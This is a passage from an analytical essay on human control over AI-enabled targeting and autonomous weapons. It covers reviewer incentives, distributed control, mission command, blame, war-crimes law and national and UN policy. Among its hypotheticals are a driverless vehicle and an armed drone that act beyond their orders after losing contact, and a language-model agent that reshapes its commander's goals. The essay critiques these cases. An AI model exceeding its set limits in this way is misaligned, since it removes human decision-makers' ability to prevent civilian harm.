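A reviewer who expects to be punished for refusing will want stronger evidence before refusing. If Reviewer C became so reluctant that C refused only four or five valid targets, C would also catch only about 25 of the wrong ones. Wrong strikes would rise from 40 to 75 even though C was as skilled as before, and further training in spotting errors would not remove the fear of punishment that caused the increase.

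*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a machine should not harm anyone's career, even where managers measure staff by how many cases they process. Small Wars Journal argues that operators should be free to dismiss even a high-confidence recommendation because of the context or a "gut feeling". Boardman and McNeish call for ways to report misuse and loss of control, and for debriefs that examine how people actually used a system. The case for protecting operators who override a machine rests more on reasoning than on experiments, but an armed force could test it by comparing how the same reviewers handle planted errors before and after the rules change.

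Rewarding refusals would create a different problem, because reviewers could meet a quota by refusing targets at random, as Reviewer B does. It would be better to assess reviewers on planted cases, some wrong and some valid, and to keep good-faith refusals out of their career records even when the target turns out to have been valid.

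## Whether control at the point of use is what matters

Training, planted errors and longer reviews aim to improve the judgement of the person who approves an attack. Some researchers think these measures focus on the wrong person. The point of use, when someone approves, launches or stops a particular attack, is only one step in a long process, and they argue that people can control a weapon without doing anything at that moment. They give three independent arguments for this view.

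### Control spread over many people

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof describes a routine bombing mission. Ekelhof's research on targeting draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, using bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, exact aim points, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a recommended mix of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked and approved the target.

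The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. Because of the cloud, the pilot will probably never see the compound or anyone near it. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is legal.

This pilot is somewhat like the light-bulb operator, who fires whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof notes that people disagree about whether pressing the switch counts as meaningful control and suggests this may be the wrong question.

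1. Whether an attack is justified depends on several judgements, such as what the target is, how many civilians might die and which weapon to use.
2. Armed forces divide these judgements among many people, most of whom finish their work before the operator starts.
3. People control an attack by making these judgements.
4. So anyone who looks only at the operator will miss most of the human control.

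*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to think about the human role. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) maps decisions made at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and shows how they can affect one another. A Modern War Institute essay goes back further, to the weapon's design. It describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, and raises the question of what control was held by the weapon's designers and by the campaign planner who authorised such strikes in remote areas.

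The evidence from Gaza and Iraq gives this argument a good deal of support. If +972's sources are right, the limit that Israeli commanders set on civilian deaths per strike mattered far more than how a reviewer handled any single file. Hawley likewise traced the Patriot shootdowns to designers and trainers. An inquiry into only the last person's decision would have missed the roles of these commanders, designers and trainers.

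Bode and Watts agree that technology and limits on use matter, but call the interaction between person and machine "the decisive element" in keeping control meaningful. They point out that operators struggle to exercise real control over air defence systems even though armed forces already use these systems in controlled settings. "Decisive" may be too strong, since the Patriot crews failed partly because of what other people had done years before. But some facts exist only at the time of the attack, and no designer or trainer could have told the crew that the object on their screen on 22 March 2003 was a British jet.

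The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) describes this problem as a growing distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. In Ekelhof's example, the distance seems harmless because the compound cannot move and the planners expect little civilian harm. The same procedure would be far more dangerous if a family had moved in since the planners last looked, much as part of the compound in Minab had become a school.

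Spreading control among several people can also leave none of them with enough of it, for example if the lawyers accept the analyst's facts without checking them and the pilot trusts both the lawyers and the analyst. A useful test is whether the armed force can name the person who made each judgement and say what that person knew. The mission Ekelhof describes would probably pass, because people examined the target, its surroundings and the choice of weapon.

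Software can make the test much harder to pass. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that AI agents built on language models can displace human judgement from the earlier steps as well. In one of the paper's examples, a commander thinks a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent can redirect sensors, choose which conflicting readings to rely on, draw on its memory of earlier events and decide when to ask a person for help.

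Davidovic requires only that human judgement be a key part of the explanation for why a strike hit one target and not another. The main explanation is often how the intelligence was combined and interpreted. If an agent did that work, breaking the commander's goal into smaller goals and changing them as it went, perhaps neither the commander's intentions nor the developers' would explain the result. Davidovic therefore thinks human judgement during development and testing is not enough for such agents.

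This argument seems too pessimistic about the hostage case. The commander's order explains why the agent searched the trucks, and a person could check its answer by looking for the hostage through a camera. The argument is stronger when the agent's conclusion rests on hundreds of weak clues that nobody can check separately. It is also unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its centre. But under its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department plans to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

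Ekelhof is right that an operator can rely on other people's judgement, as everyone in a large organisation must. But that argument does not justify relying on earlier steps that software has taken over.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea of control. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. An enemy can jam the radio link that such oversight requires, and waiting for a person may lose the speed that made the system useful.

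Armies have long had the same problem with human subordinates, who may be out of contact when something unexpected happens. Many Western armies deal with it through mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues propose directing autonomous machines in the same way. Accountability would then rest on the rules and controls of the whole unit, not on one person's ability to override the machine.

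An imaginary medical evacuation illustrates the idea. A commander needs to get a badly wounded soldier to surgery, and the only safe option is a driverless vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks one that runs partly under trees and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and going round it would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

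Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and they may be right about an evacuation, since a long wait could have killed the soldier. An attack would be different. Suppose an armed drone has orders to ask before any strike that might kill more than two civilians. It finds its target next to five civilians, loses its link to the commander and attacks anyway, because the purpose of the mission was to destroy the target. If the commander approved the strike a few minutes later, that would not be control, because by then no decision could save the five civilians.

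The operator who shot down Flight 752 also went ahead when nobody answered. For attacks that might kill civilians, the sensible default is for a weapon to hold its fire if it has to ask and gets no reply. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons proposed a related safeguard in an April 2026 text, asking states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters. A weapon with the evacuation vehicle's freedom to relax its limits would have trouble meeting that condition.

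Mission command also depends on a capable person at the scene. A sergeant with orders to clear a building may find a family inside, understand that the commander did not expect this, and change the plan. The commander gives up control over details because the sergeant will use judgement. If a machine replaces the sergeant, the commander is just as far away, and there may be nobody left who can recognise that the order no longer makes sense.

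Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines fit mission command only in part. They concentrate on six of its principles and list only one, accepting risk, as clearly applicable to machines. They list mutual trust as not applicable. The other four, shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, apply only in some circumstances. A machine would need these four most if it had to decide whether an unexpected attack was what its commander wanted.

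Some of the disagreement is about words. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff counts the processes and rules people create to govern war as human control. By that definition, a commander who sets a purpose, a limit and a reporting rule is already exercising control. Calling this "command" changes little, but the evacuation example does contain the practical idea that orders to a machine should specify when it must report back and what it does if the link fails.

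### Attacks with no one in the loop

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further than Ekelhof or Hepworth. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

1. People control a tool if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and can restrict its effects.
2. Before launching an autonomous weapon, they can restrict its range, munitions, sensors, target description, location and operating time.
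3. So, if they understand the weapon and set suitable restrictions, they control it even without being able to intervene later.

Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. Artillery crews and soldiers who lay anti-tank mines cannot call back their weapons, and Wood thinks it would be odd to conclude that they never have control. Like Horowitz and Scharre, Wood objects to standards that would rule out existing missile defences.

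One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users could keep it away from building sites, or launch it over farmland only at night, when tanks are operating but farmers are unlikely to be working.

This would usually work, but farmers sometimes harvest through the night, for example to finish before rain. Suppose the weapon's users expect 20 tanks and no tractors in the area, and five tractors turn up. If the weapon attacks everything that fits its target description, one in five of its strikes will hit a farmer. The users planned carefully, but they relied on a prediction of what would be in the area, and nobody was watching to see whether it was right.

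Wood would probably answer that the users still controlled the weapon and had bad luck, or were careless if they should have known about the harvest. The paper similarly treats someone who fires blindly into the air as controlling the gun but using it with gross negligence. This is a reasonable use of the word "control", and it makes clear that the shooter is to blame. But a weapon can then be under control even when nobody has made an informed judgement about whom it will hit, and that judgement is the reason most people want a human involved.

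Wood's argument also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood adds that the argument only rebuts the claim that the weapons it covers must be out of control, and is not a case for using them.

The most persuasive part of the paper compares autonomous weapons with decision support. Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has decided, and "will-offloading" if the person lets it decide. An officer who spends a day working out where and when an anti-tank weapon may operate could easily have more influence over who dies than a reviewer who approves a target every 20 seconds. So having a person at the point of use does not by itself make one system better controlled than another.

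In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) gives reasons why adding a person might do harm. The paper discusses CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, that person draws a box around the area to search, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. But the drones may share information and change their behaviour too quickly for anyone to follow. Davidovic argues that if the drones make fewer mistakes without the person, nobody can defend keeping the person there on grounds of safety.

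A person's approval can also lose its value during testing. Developers test a weapon together with its operators and may change the display if they perform badly together. Suppose operators keep rejecting a correct target because an object beside it looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading detail, the operators accept the target and the test scores improve. Davidovic doubts that the operators still have meaningful control when developers have adjusted the display to make them agree with the machine.

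This problem is serious, but developers can test for it by showing operators a case in which the object really is a school bus. If operators using the new display approve that strike too, the developers have removed information the operators needed. If the operators still catch the error, the new display is an improvement.

Whether a person makes results worse also depends on what they can do. In missile defence, an operator who refuses a correct target may get the whole crew killed. But when software proposes attacks on people and the reviewer can only accept or refuse, the reviewer cannot add wrong strikes to the list. If 5 of 100 proposals are wrong, the worst a reviewer can do is approve all five. Refusing ten valid targets as well would not directly kill any more civilians.

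A reviewer's veto could cost lives even in a planned strike on a house. Civilians may walk into the area while the reviewer is thinking, and fighters who escape may go on to kill people. An army might also let its software propose targets on weaker evidence because it expects the reviewer to catch the mistakes. Still, it is much easier to see how a veto could cost lives in missile defence.

People want human control for more than one reason, so better average accuracy would not settle the matter either. Bode lists five goals raised in the international debate: keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's errors, providing a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. Suppose autonomous drones wrongly kill people in 2 attacks out of 100, and drones that need a person's approval do so in 3. The autonomous drones are safer, but someone should still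 have to answer for the two wrongful attacks.

The dignity objection is that a machine should not kill a person unless a human being has considered whether that person should die. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since the victim of the third wrongful attack would presumably have preferred the more accurate drone. The objection also doesn't support token approval, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly considered whether he should die. It implies that no attack should go ahead without a real decision about each person.

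Davidovic questions whether the number of targets makes a moral difference. An operator might choose to attack one person who wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base from enemy territory, or might set a defence system to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no significant difference between the two.

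That holds only if a description written in advance provides information as good as the operator has at the point of use. This could be true for missiles, which do not surrender, but it will rarely be true for people. The description covers only what its writers foresaw, while an operator looking at one soldier can notice something they left out, such as that he has dropped the launcher and raised his hands.

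### Two cases

The two sides disagree less than some of their slogans suggest. Bode (2025) recommended giving people specific roles across a system's whole life cycle "rather than just at the point of use". Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, similarly calls for a careful classification of the ways people can exert control. The two sides still disagree mainly about when earlier decisions are enough without a person's judgement about each target. That depends on how predictable the setting is, how long and how widely the weapon operates, and whether its target is an object or a person. The two invented cases below are near opposite ends of the range.

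| | A ship's missile defence | A drone searching a town |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Shoot down missiles flying at the ship | Find and attack enemy fighters |
| Setting | Open sea, with known friendly aircraft | Streets where residents live and work |
| Area and time | A few kilometres around the ship, while an attack is likely | 2 km by 2 km, for two hours |
| What marks a target | Speed, height and direction | Appearance, behaviour and objects carried |
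| Likely result of wrongly holding fire | The missile hits the ship | The fighter escapes, for now |

If a ship's radar detects eight missiles 25 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres per second, they will arrive in about 83 seconds. Someone who had to approve each shot would have about ten seconds per missile, even if the interceptors took no time to reach their targets. That person would also see only the radar data that the software already had.

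The officers can make a much better judgement beforehand. They might restrict automatic fire to objects flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. This rule would have protected Iran Air Flight 655, which was too high and never reached 400 knots, or about 206 metres per second. The rule would not stop a fighter attacking from higher up, as the crew of the *Vincennes* feared, so the officers would need to handle that threat separately. Aegis allows this because, according to Davidovic, it can operate at four levels of autonomy, and a commander can choose different levels for different threats.

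Ekelhof and Wood are largely right about this case. Bode and Watts say operators must be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions, which would be too strict if it applied to every shot. But the ship still needs a person at the point of use. A friendly jet might fly low and fast enough to fit the rule, or electronic interference might make the system detect a missile that isn't there, as it did in Iraq. Someone has to know which aircraft are nearby, decide whether automatic fire is still appropriate and switch it off when it is not. Passive supervisors would struggle to do this, so the ship should use the automatic mode only for short periods.

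In the town, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour can cross this area in 24 minutes, or five times during the drone's mission. A street that was empty at launch may be full of children when school ends. A fighter may surrender or be wounded, and a resident may pick up a tool that looks like a weapon. The commander cannot foresee these changes, and a rule covering them all would have to describe most of what people do in a town.

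Tighter limits would help only up to a point. Restricting the drone to one building for five minutes would make the forecast much better, but a commander who knows that much about one building can probably also have someone look at it before the strike.

For this mission, Bode and Watts have the better argument. Someone should see current images of each target, have enough time and information to judge them, and be able to stop the attack. If the enemy jams the link, the drone should not attack. A fighter who escapes as a result may kill soldiers or civilians the next day. An army could reduce that risk by sending another drone or a patrol, whereas the ship may not get a second chance.

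Approval in the town would still not be enough if the earlier decisions were bad. If the rules allow 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter, a perfectly informed operator may follow them and approve the strike. If the drone carries only a large bomb, the operator can refuse the attack but cannot make it smaller. Ekelhof's point about planners and commanders therefore applies here too, though a person is still needed at the end of the process.

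Many real missions fall between these two cases. A weapon that hunts tanks for 20 minutes in an empty desert is closer to the ship's defences, because tanks are fairly distinctive and few civilians are likely to be nearby. If the same weapon searches for six hours and the front line moves through a village, the mission becomes more like the town case. The commander should then have to bring a person back into the decision or end the search.

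## Responsibility without effective control

Bringing a person into the decision gives the public and the courts someone to blame if the attack goes wrong. Blaming that person is fair when they had a real chance to prevent the mistake. But when their control was only nominal, they may take the blame for a failure that designers, trainers or commanders largely caused.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for a person who is held responsible for a system they don't effectively control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology because people can go on believing that the machine works.

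One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored a clogged pipe for weeks. A presidential commission described many such problems, yet it wrote early in its report that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident".

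Safety rules can also make people responsible for systems they don't effectively control. Under American rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring autopilots. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Under its certification standards, the autopilot had not failed, so the failure could only be the crew's. The maker of a targeting system could similarly argue that the software only proposed a target and a person accepted it.

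Operators do not always take the blame for an accident. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had been investigating the case for months before the public heard about it.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people hold a human more responsible for a machine's mistakes when the machine has a manual mode, even if the human lacked the time or ability to switch to it. Their research concerns civilian technology such as self-driving cars, but an air defence operator with a few seconds to veto a launch is in much the same position.

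### Two official accounts of human error

After the *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, Rear Admiral Fogarty wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense report that the ship's Aegis combat system had "functioned as designed". When some of the findings leaked, the press blamed the crew rather than the system, as in Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. This is close to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over, since the Aegis displays had made it easier for the crew to make mistakes.

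But the Navy did not punish the crew. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct. One officer had received a letter of censure, but Admiral Crowe recommended withdrawing it, partly because a letter meant as private advice could not stay private in such a public case. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci agreed. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran because it had started the gun battle and let an airliner fly into it. He also asked for better displays.

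The official account therefore used the crew's errors to explain the accident but blamed no American for it, which doesn't fit the crumple zone idea very well. Captain Rogers also had more than nominal control, although he was relying on false reports.

Iran's account of Flight 752 is a better example of responsibility without effective control. The Canadian report *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* criticized Iranian leaders for focusing "exclusively on the [surface-to-air missile] operator's decisions". The investigators thought the unit's commanders should have noticed that the launcher was misaligned. In 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years.

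If Iran's account is right, the man who fired bears some of the blame, because he launched without the permission he needed and could have held his fire. The objection is to how Iran divided the blame. Officials who could have closed the airspace had hours to consider doing so, while he had less than a minute.

### Is nominal control worse than none?

If an operator with only nominal control mainly absorbs blame, an armed force might do less harm by openly letting the machine decide. Someone who approves attacks without being able to judge them prevents few or no mistakes. But having an operator to blame reduces the pressure on the people who could fix the system, and it reassures the public that somebody has checked each target. If nobody approved attacks, commanders and manufacturers would have to defend the weapon itself, and might have to accept tighter limits on it.

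Villar, who studies international law at the University of Aberdeen, supports the claim about reassurance in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (April 2026). The AI company Anthropic had refused to let its models be part of fully autonomous weapons, and Villar objects that this line makes human approval look like the central safeguard. People accept military operations as legitimate partly because they believe soldiers take care to spare civilians. According to Villar, an operator who receives a finished target profile lacks the context needed to take that care, so the legitimacy is "purely illusory". That conclusion is too strong if the operator can also examine independent evidence. Villar also thinks autonomous weapons undermine judgement, and does not recommend them as a more honest alternative.

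The claim that blaming a low-level operator shields the people above them has less support. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports an experiment in which 520 people read about a hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. Some versions of the story met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions and others did not. When the conditions were not met, participants put more blame on the hospital's board and on the IT staff who had designed the system, but they blamed the nurse operating it equally in both cases.

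Participants did not blame the nurse less because the system was badly designed, but they did not blame anyone else less because of the nurse's role either. However, they had a full description of who did what, whereas after a real strike the armed force under suspicion controls much of that information.

Defenders of the approval step can reply that even a weak check stops some errors. A reviewer who catches 5 wrong targets out of 100 prevents five attacks that should never have happened. Strictly speaking, this reviewer's control is weak and not nominal, because their judgement changes some outcomes. The value of such a check depends on what commanders do because they have it. Suppose reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong targets, and the reassurance of having reviewers leads commanders to multiply the number of proposed targets by *g*. If the software's error rate stays the same, more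 wrong strikes go ahead than without any review whenever

*g* × (1 − *c*) > 1.

Reviewers who catch 20 per cent of the errors can make up for a 25 per cent increase in targets but not for a doubling. If they catch none, any increase in targets lets more errors through.

This calculation leaves out some things that people at the approval step can do. Someone who normally approves everything may still refuse to bomb a hospital, and can later describe what happened. Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from officers who worked with it.

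A court or a parliament can question a named reviewer, but someone who must answer for a decision does not necessarily feel responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

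A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a strike is in a position a little like that of the participants with one action, although refusing a strike spares the target, whereas rejecting every action did not save the drone. If the result carries over, also being able to order more surveillance or a smaller weapon might make reviewers feel more responsible. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add choices that make no real difference.

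The argument against nominal control is persuasive when commanders use an operator's approval to justify more strikes or looser limits. But it is a poor reason to remove the operator, because an armed force might not then accept tighter limits. A government could admit that nobody checks the targets and continue the strikes.

### Decisions that are not one's own

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Accountability concerns who deserves blame or punishment, answerability concerns who can explain and justify a decision, and attributability concerns whose decision it really was. A decision is attributable to a person if it reflects that person's own value judgements, as when a lenient judge passes light sentences.

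An "attributability gap" arises when a tool's built-in values significantly influence a decision and the person making it has not endorsed them. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter follows a program's ranking of job applicants without knowing how it weighs experience against education. The recruiter makes the final choice, but it does not express what she values in a candidate. This can happen even if the program makes no factual error. Zeiser thinks the gap remains even if its built-in values happen to match the recruiter's, because she could not see what they were.

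Zeiser's examples come from hiring and medicine, but the same could happen in targeting. Suppose one possible target is a senior commander in a crowded apartment block and another is a junior fighter alone on a road. A program that ranks targets by military importance puts the commander first, while one that gives more weight to civilian lives may put the fighter first. An officer who has time for only one target and picks the one ranked first has made a choice between military gain and civilian lives, perhaps without noticing.

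Zeiser suggests showing users the values built into a tool so that they can decide whether to endorse them, or letting users adjust the tool to fit their own values. Another option is a tool that only describes the facts and leaves the decision to the user, though descriptions also contain value judgements. For example, the evidence a program should require before it labels a man a fighter depends on how bad it would be to mislabel a civilian.

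Military decisions arguably shouldn't express personal values, which is a good reason to let commanders, rather than individual reviewers, choose the settings for a ranking. Rules of engagement impose other people's judgements on everyone, and an army in which reviewers each adjusted the ranking to suit their own values would be alarming. But soldiers can read their rules of engagement and find out who issued them. If an engineer picked the weights in a ranking, or a program learned them from past strikes, the decision may not reflect the judgement of anyone with the authority to make it.

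### Who could answer in law

Some philosophers doubt that AI causes many harms for which nobody is responsible. They argue that negligence and recklessness cover most cases, because somebody usually took an unreasonable risk or should have known better. They may be right about moral blame, but the law of war crimes generally requires more than carelessness.

The operator is the easiest person to identify but can be very hard to convict. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. An operator who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack civilians. An attack that causes excessive civilian harm is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav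 Galić, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

The difference between intent and recklessness matters for a reviewer who approves everything while knowing that one proposal in ten is wrong. A court that required intent might acquit, because the reviewer does not want to kill civilians and each target is probably lawful. A court that accepted recklessness could convict, because the reviewer knew of a serious risk and took it without opening the file. A reviewer who did not know the error rate would be harder to convict under either standard, so an armed force that wanted to protect its reviewers would have a reason not to tell them.

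Commanders answer personally for strikes they approve and for orders to skip checks. They can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Under command responsibility, a commander can be liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator whom the software misled may not have committed one either. Even a commander who supervised the AI very poorly might therefore escape liability under this rule, although its "should have known" standard seems well suited to careless supervision.

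A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical officer who receives a target at 2.47 a.m. from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. Analysts the officer has never met spent 16 hours building the file. The legal test is still what a reasonable commander would do, but published Australian doctrine does not explain how to apply it to such a recommendation, so the officer invents a procedure on the spot.

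The article discusses this as command responsibility, although an officer who authorises a strike answers for their own decision. Its most useful proposal for later investigations is to record which model recommended each target, the model's confidence level and what staff did to verify the result. A court could then see what the commander knew. Senior Israeli commanders in Gaza reportedly did not receive these details.

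A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if nobody can prove a crime by a particular soldier. This makes state responsibility especially useful when many people each contributed a little to a wrongful attack. Canada's Prime Minister took this approach to Flight 752 in a statement holding Iran's civilian and military authorities "fully responsible". *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers American accountability for that strike.

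Enforcement is difficult because a state can often avoid a judgment. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the two countries settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

Developers are further from the attack and usually know nothing about it in advance, which makes a criminal case unlikely. Civil claims can fail too. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because the deaths resulted from combat. American law also partly protects contractors who follow the government's specifications and warn it of dangers they know about. A company that hid a fault in its targeting software could lose that protection, but the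 combat rule might still block the claim. Pressure to fix such faults therefore has to come largely from the government that buys the software.

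## What laws, treaties and military policies require

Courts examine an attack after it has gone wrong, but laws, treaties and military policies can set requirements in advance. A rule that only requires a human to approve each strike allows nominal control, because a reviewer can comply by approving every target without reading the information about it. Such approval would not satisfy a rule that requires someone to verify each target.

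### The duty to verify targets

The most important rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds them too.

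This rule concerns how well a decision is made. The reviewer who approved fifty targets without opening the files verified nothing, even though all fifty happened to be lawful. But Article 57 does not require the person who approves an attack to do all the checking, so Ekelhof's F-16 pilot could rely on the analysts and lawyers who had examined the compound.

The duty also allows the use of machines. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal called the duty "high but not absolute". It held that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and have their forces use available technical means to identify targets. On that reading, an army with software that compares old and new satellite images may have to use it before bombing a compound that analysts listed as a target years ago.

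Much depends on the word "feasible", which several arms treaties define as practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. The operator who shot down Flight 752 had 43 seconds, and little was feasible beyond calling the coordination centre. By contrast, if +972's sources are right, the army could have spent far longer than 20 seconds reviewing each of Lavender's targets, so it is hard to see why a fuller check was not feasible.

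When an army chooses how many houses to bomb in a week, it can also choose to bomb fewer, so its own schedule is a poor excuse for skipping checks. It could reasonably count staff shortages and its analysts' other work among the circumstances if the enemy had set the pace.

The Protocol does not specify when relying on software counts as verification. If tests show that a program is right 95 per cent of the time in similar conditions, a commander has some basis for relying on it. But if a camera is already over the target and checking the target through it would take two minutes, that check is feasible and could catch some of the remaining errors. A duty to do everything feasible would seem to require the check, however accurate the program is.

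### American, British and NATO policy

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, sets US policy. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version was still current in May 2026, when Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani described it in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

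"Judgment" refers to the quality of a decision, but the directive sets no minimum level. US officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. For example, a system defending against drones may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition in a city. This flexibility is sensible, but if no level of judgment is too low in principle, an outsider cannot tell when a weapon fails to meet the requirement.

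The requirement also concerns design, and a weapon can allow its operator to exercise judgment even if the operator never does. The directive adds realistic testing, legal reviews and training, which make good judgment more likely, but it does not require a person in the loop. Mako and Al-Thani write that commanders and operators must in practice be able to override a system when necessary, but the directive also allows for autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

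They generally see merit in the flexible standard, but conclude from the reports about Lavender that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" in a long war. They suggest minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

A US law of 1987 has firmer wording. It forbids federal agencies to support command systems that could fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, roughly the first minutes of flight, without an "affirmative human decision" made "at an appropriate level of authority". Congress passed it during the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The law does not apply to Patriot and Phalanx, because they engage their targets later or at much lower altitudes, although Bode and Watts's account can make it look like a general limit on automatic air defence.

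Even where it applies, the law requires a human to make the decision but does not specify what that person must know. A missile's boost phase lasts only a few minutes, so an officer might have to decide based on a single sensor warning.

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. "Involvement" is the weakest of the usual terms, since even an operator who presses a fire button whenever a light bulb comes on is involved in every shot. In their work for the British defence laboratory, Boardman and McNeish make the phrase more specific by asking about time, understanding and freedom of choice, but the policy's wording does not require officials to consider any of these.

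In 2021, the NATO allies adopted principles for the responsible use of AI that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover more than the American directive on weapons because they apply to AI in general, including software that only recommends targets. However, they are not legally binding, and each ally decides what is "appropriate".

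### Whether a token approval avoids the UN text

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has tried to agree on common wording. In 2023, states told it to formulate elements of a possible "instrument", a deliberately vague word that could mean a treaty or something weaker. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

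The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS describes an autonomous weapon as one able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Setting the target's parameters in advance does not count as intervention, so marking out an area for a Harpy to search does not exclude the weapon from the definition.

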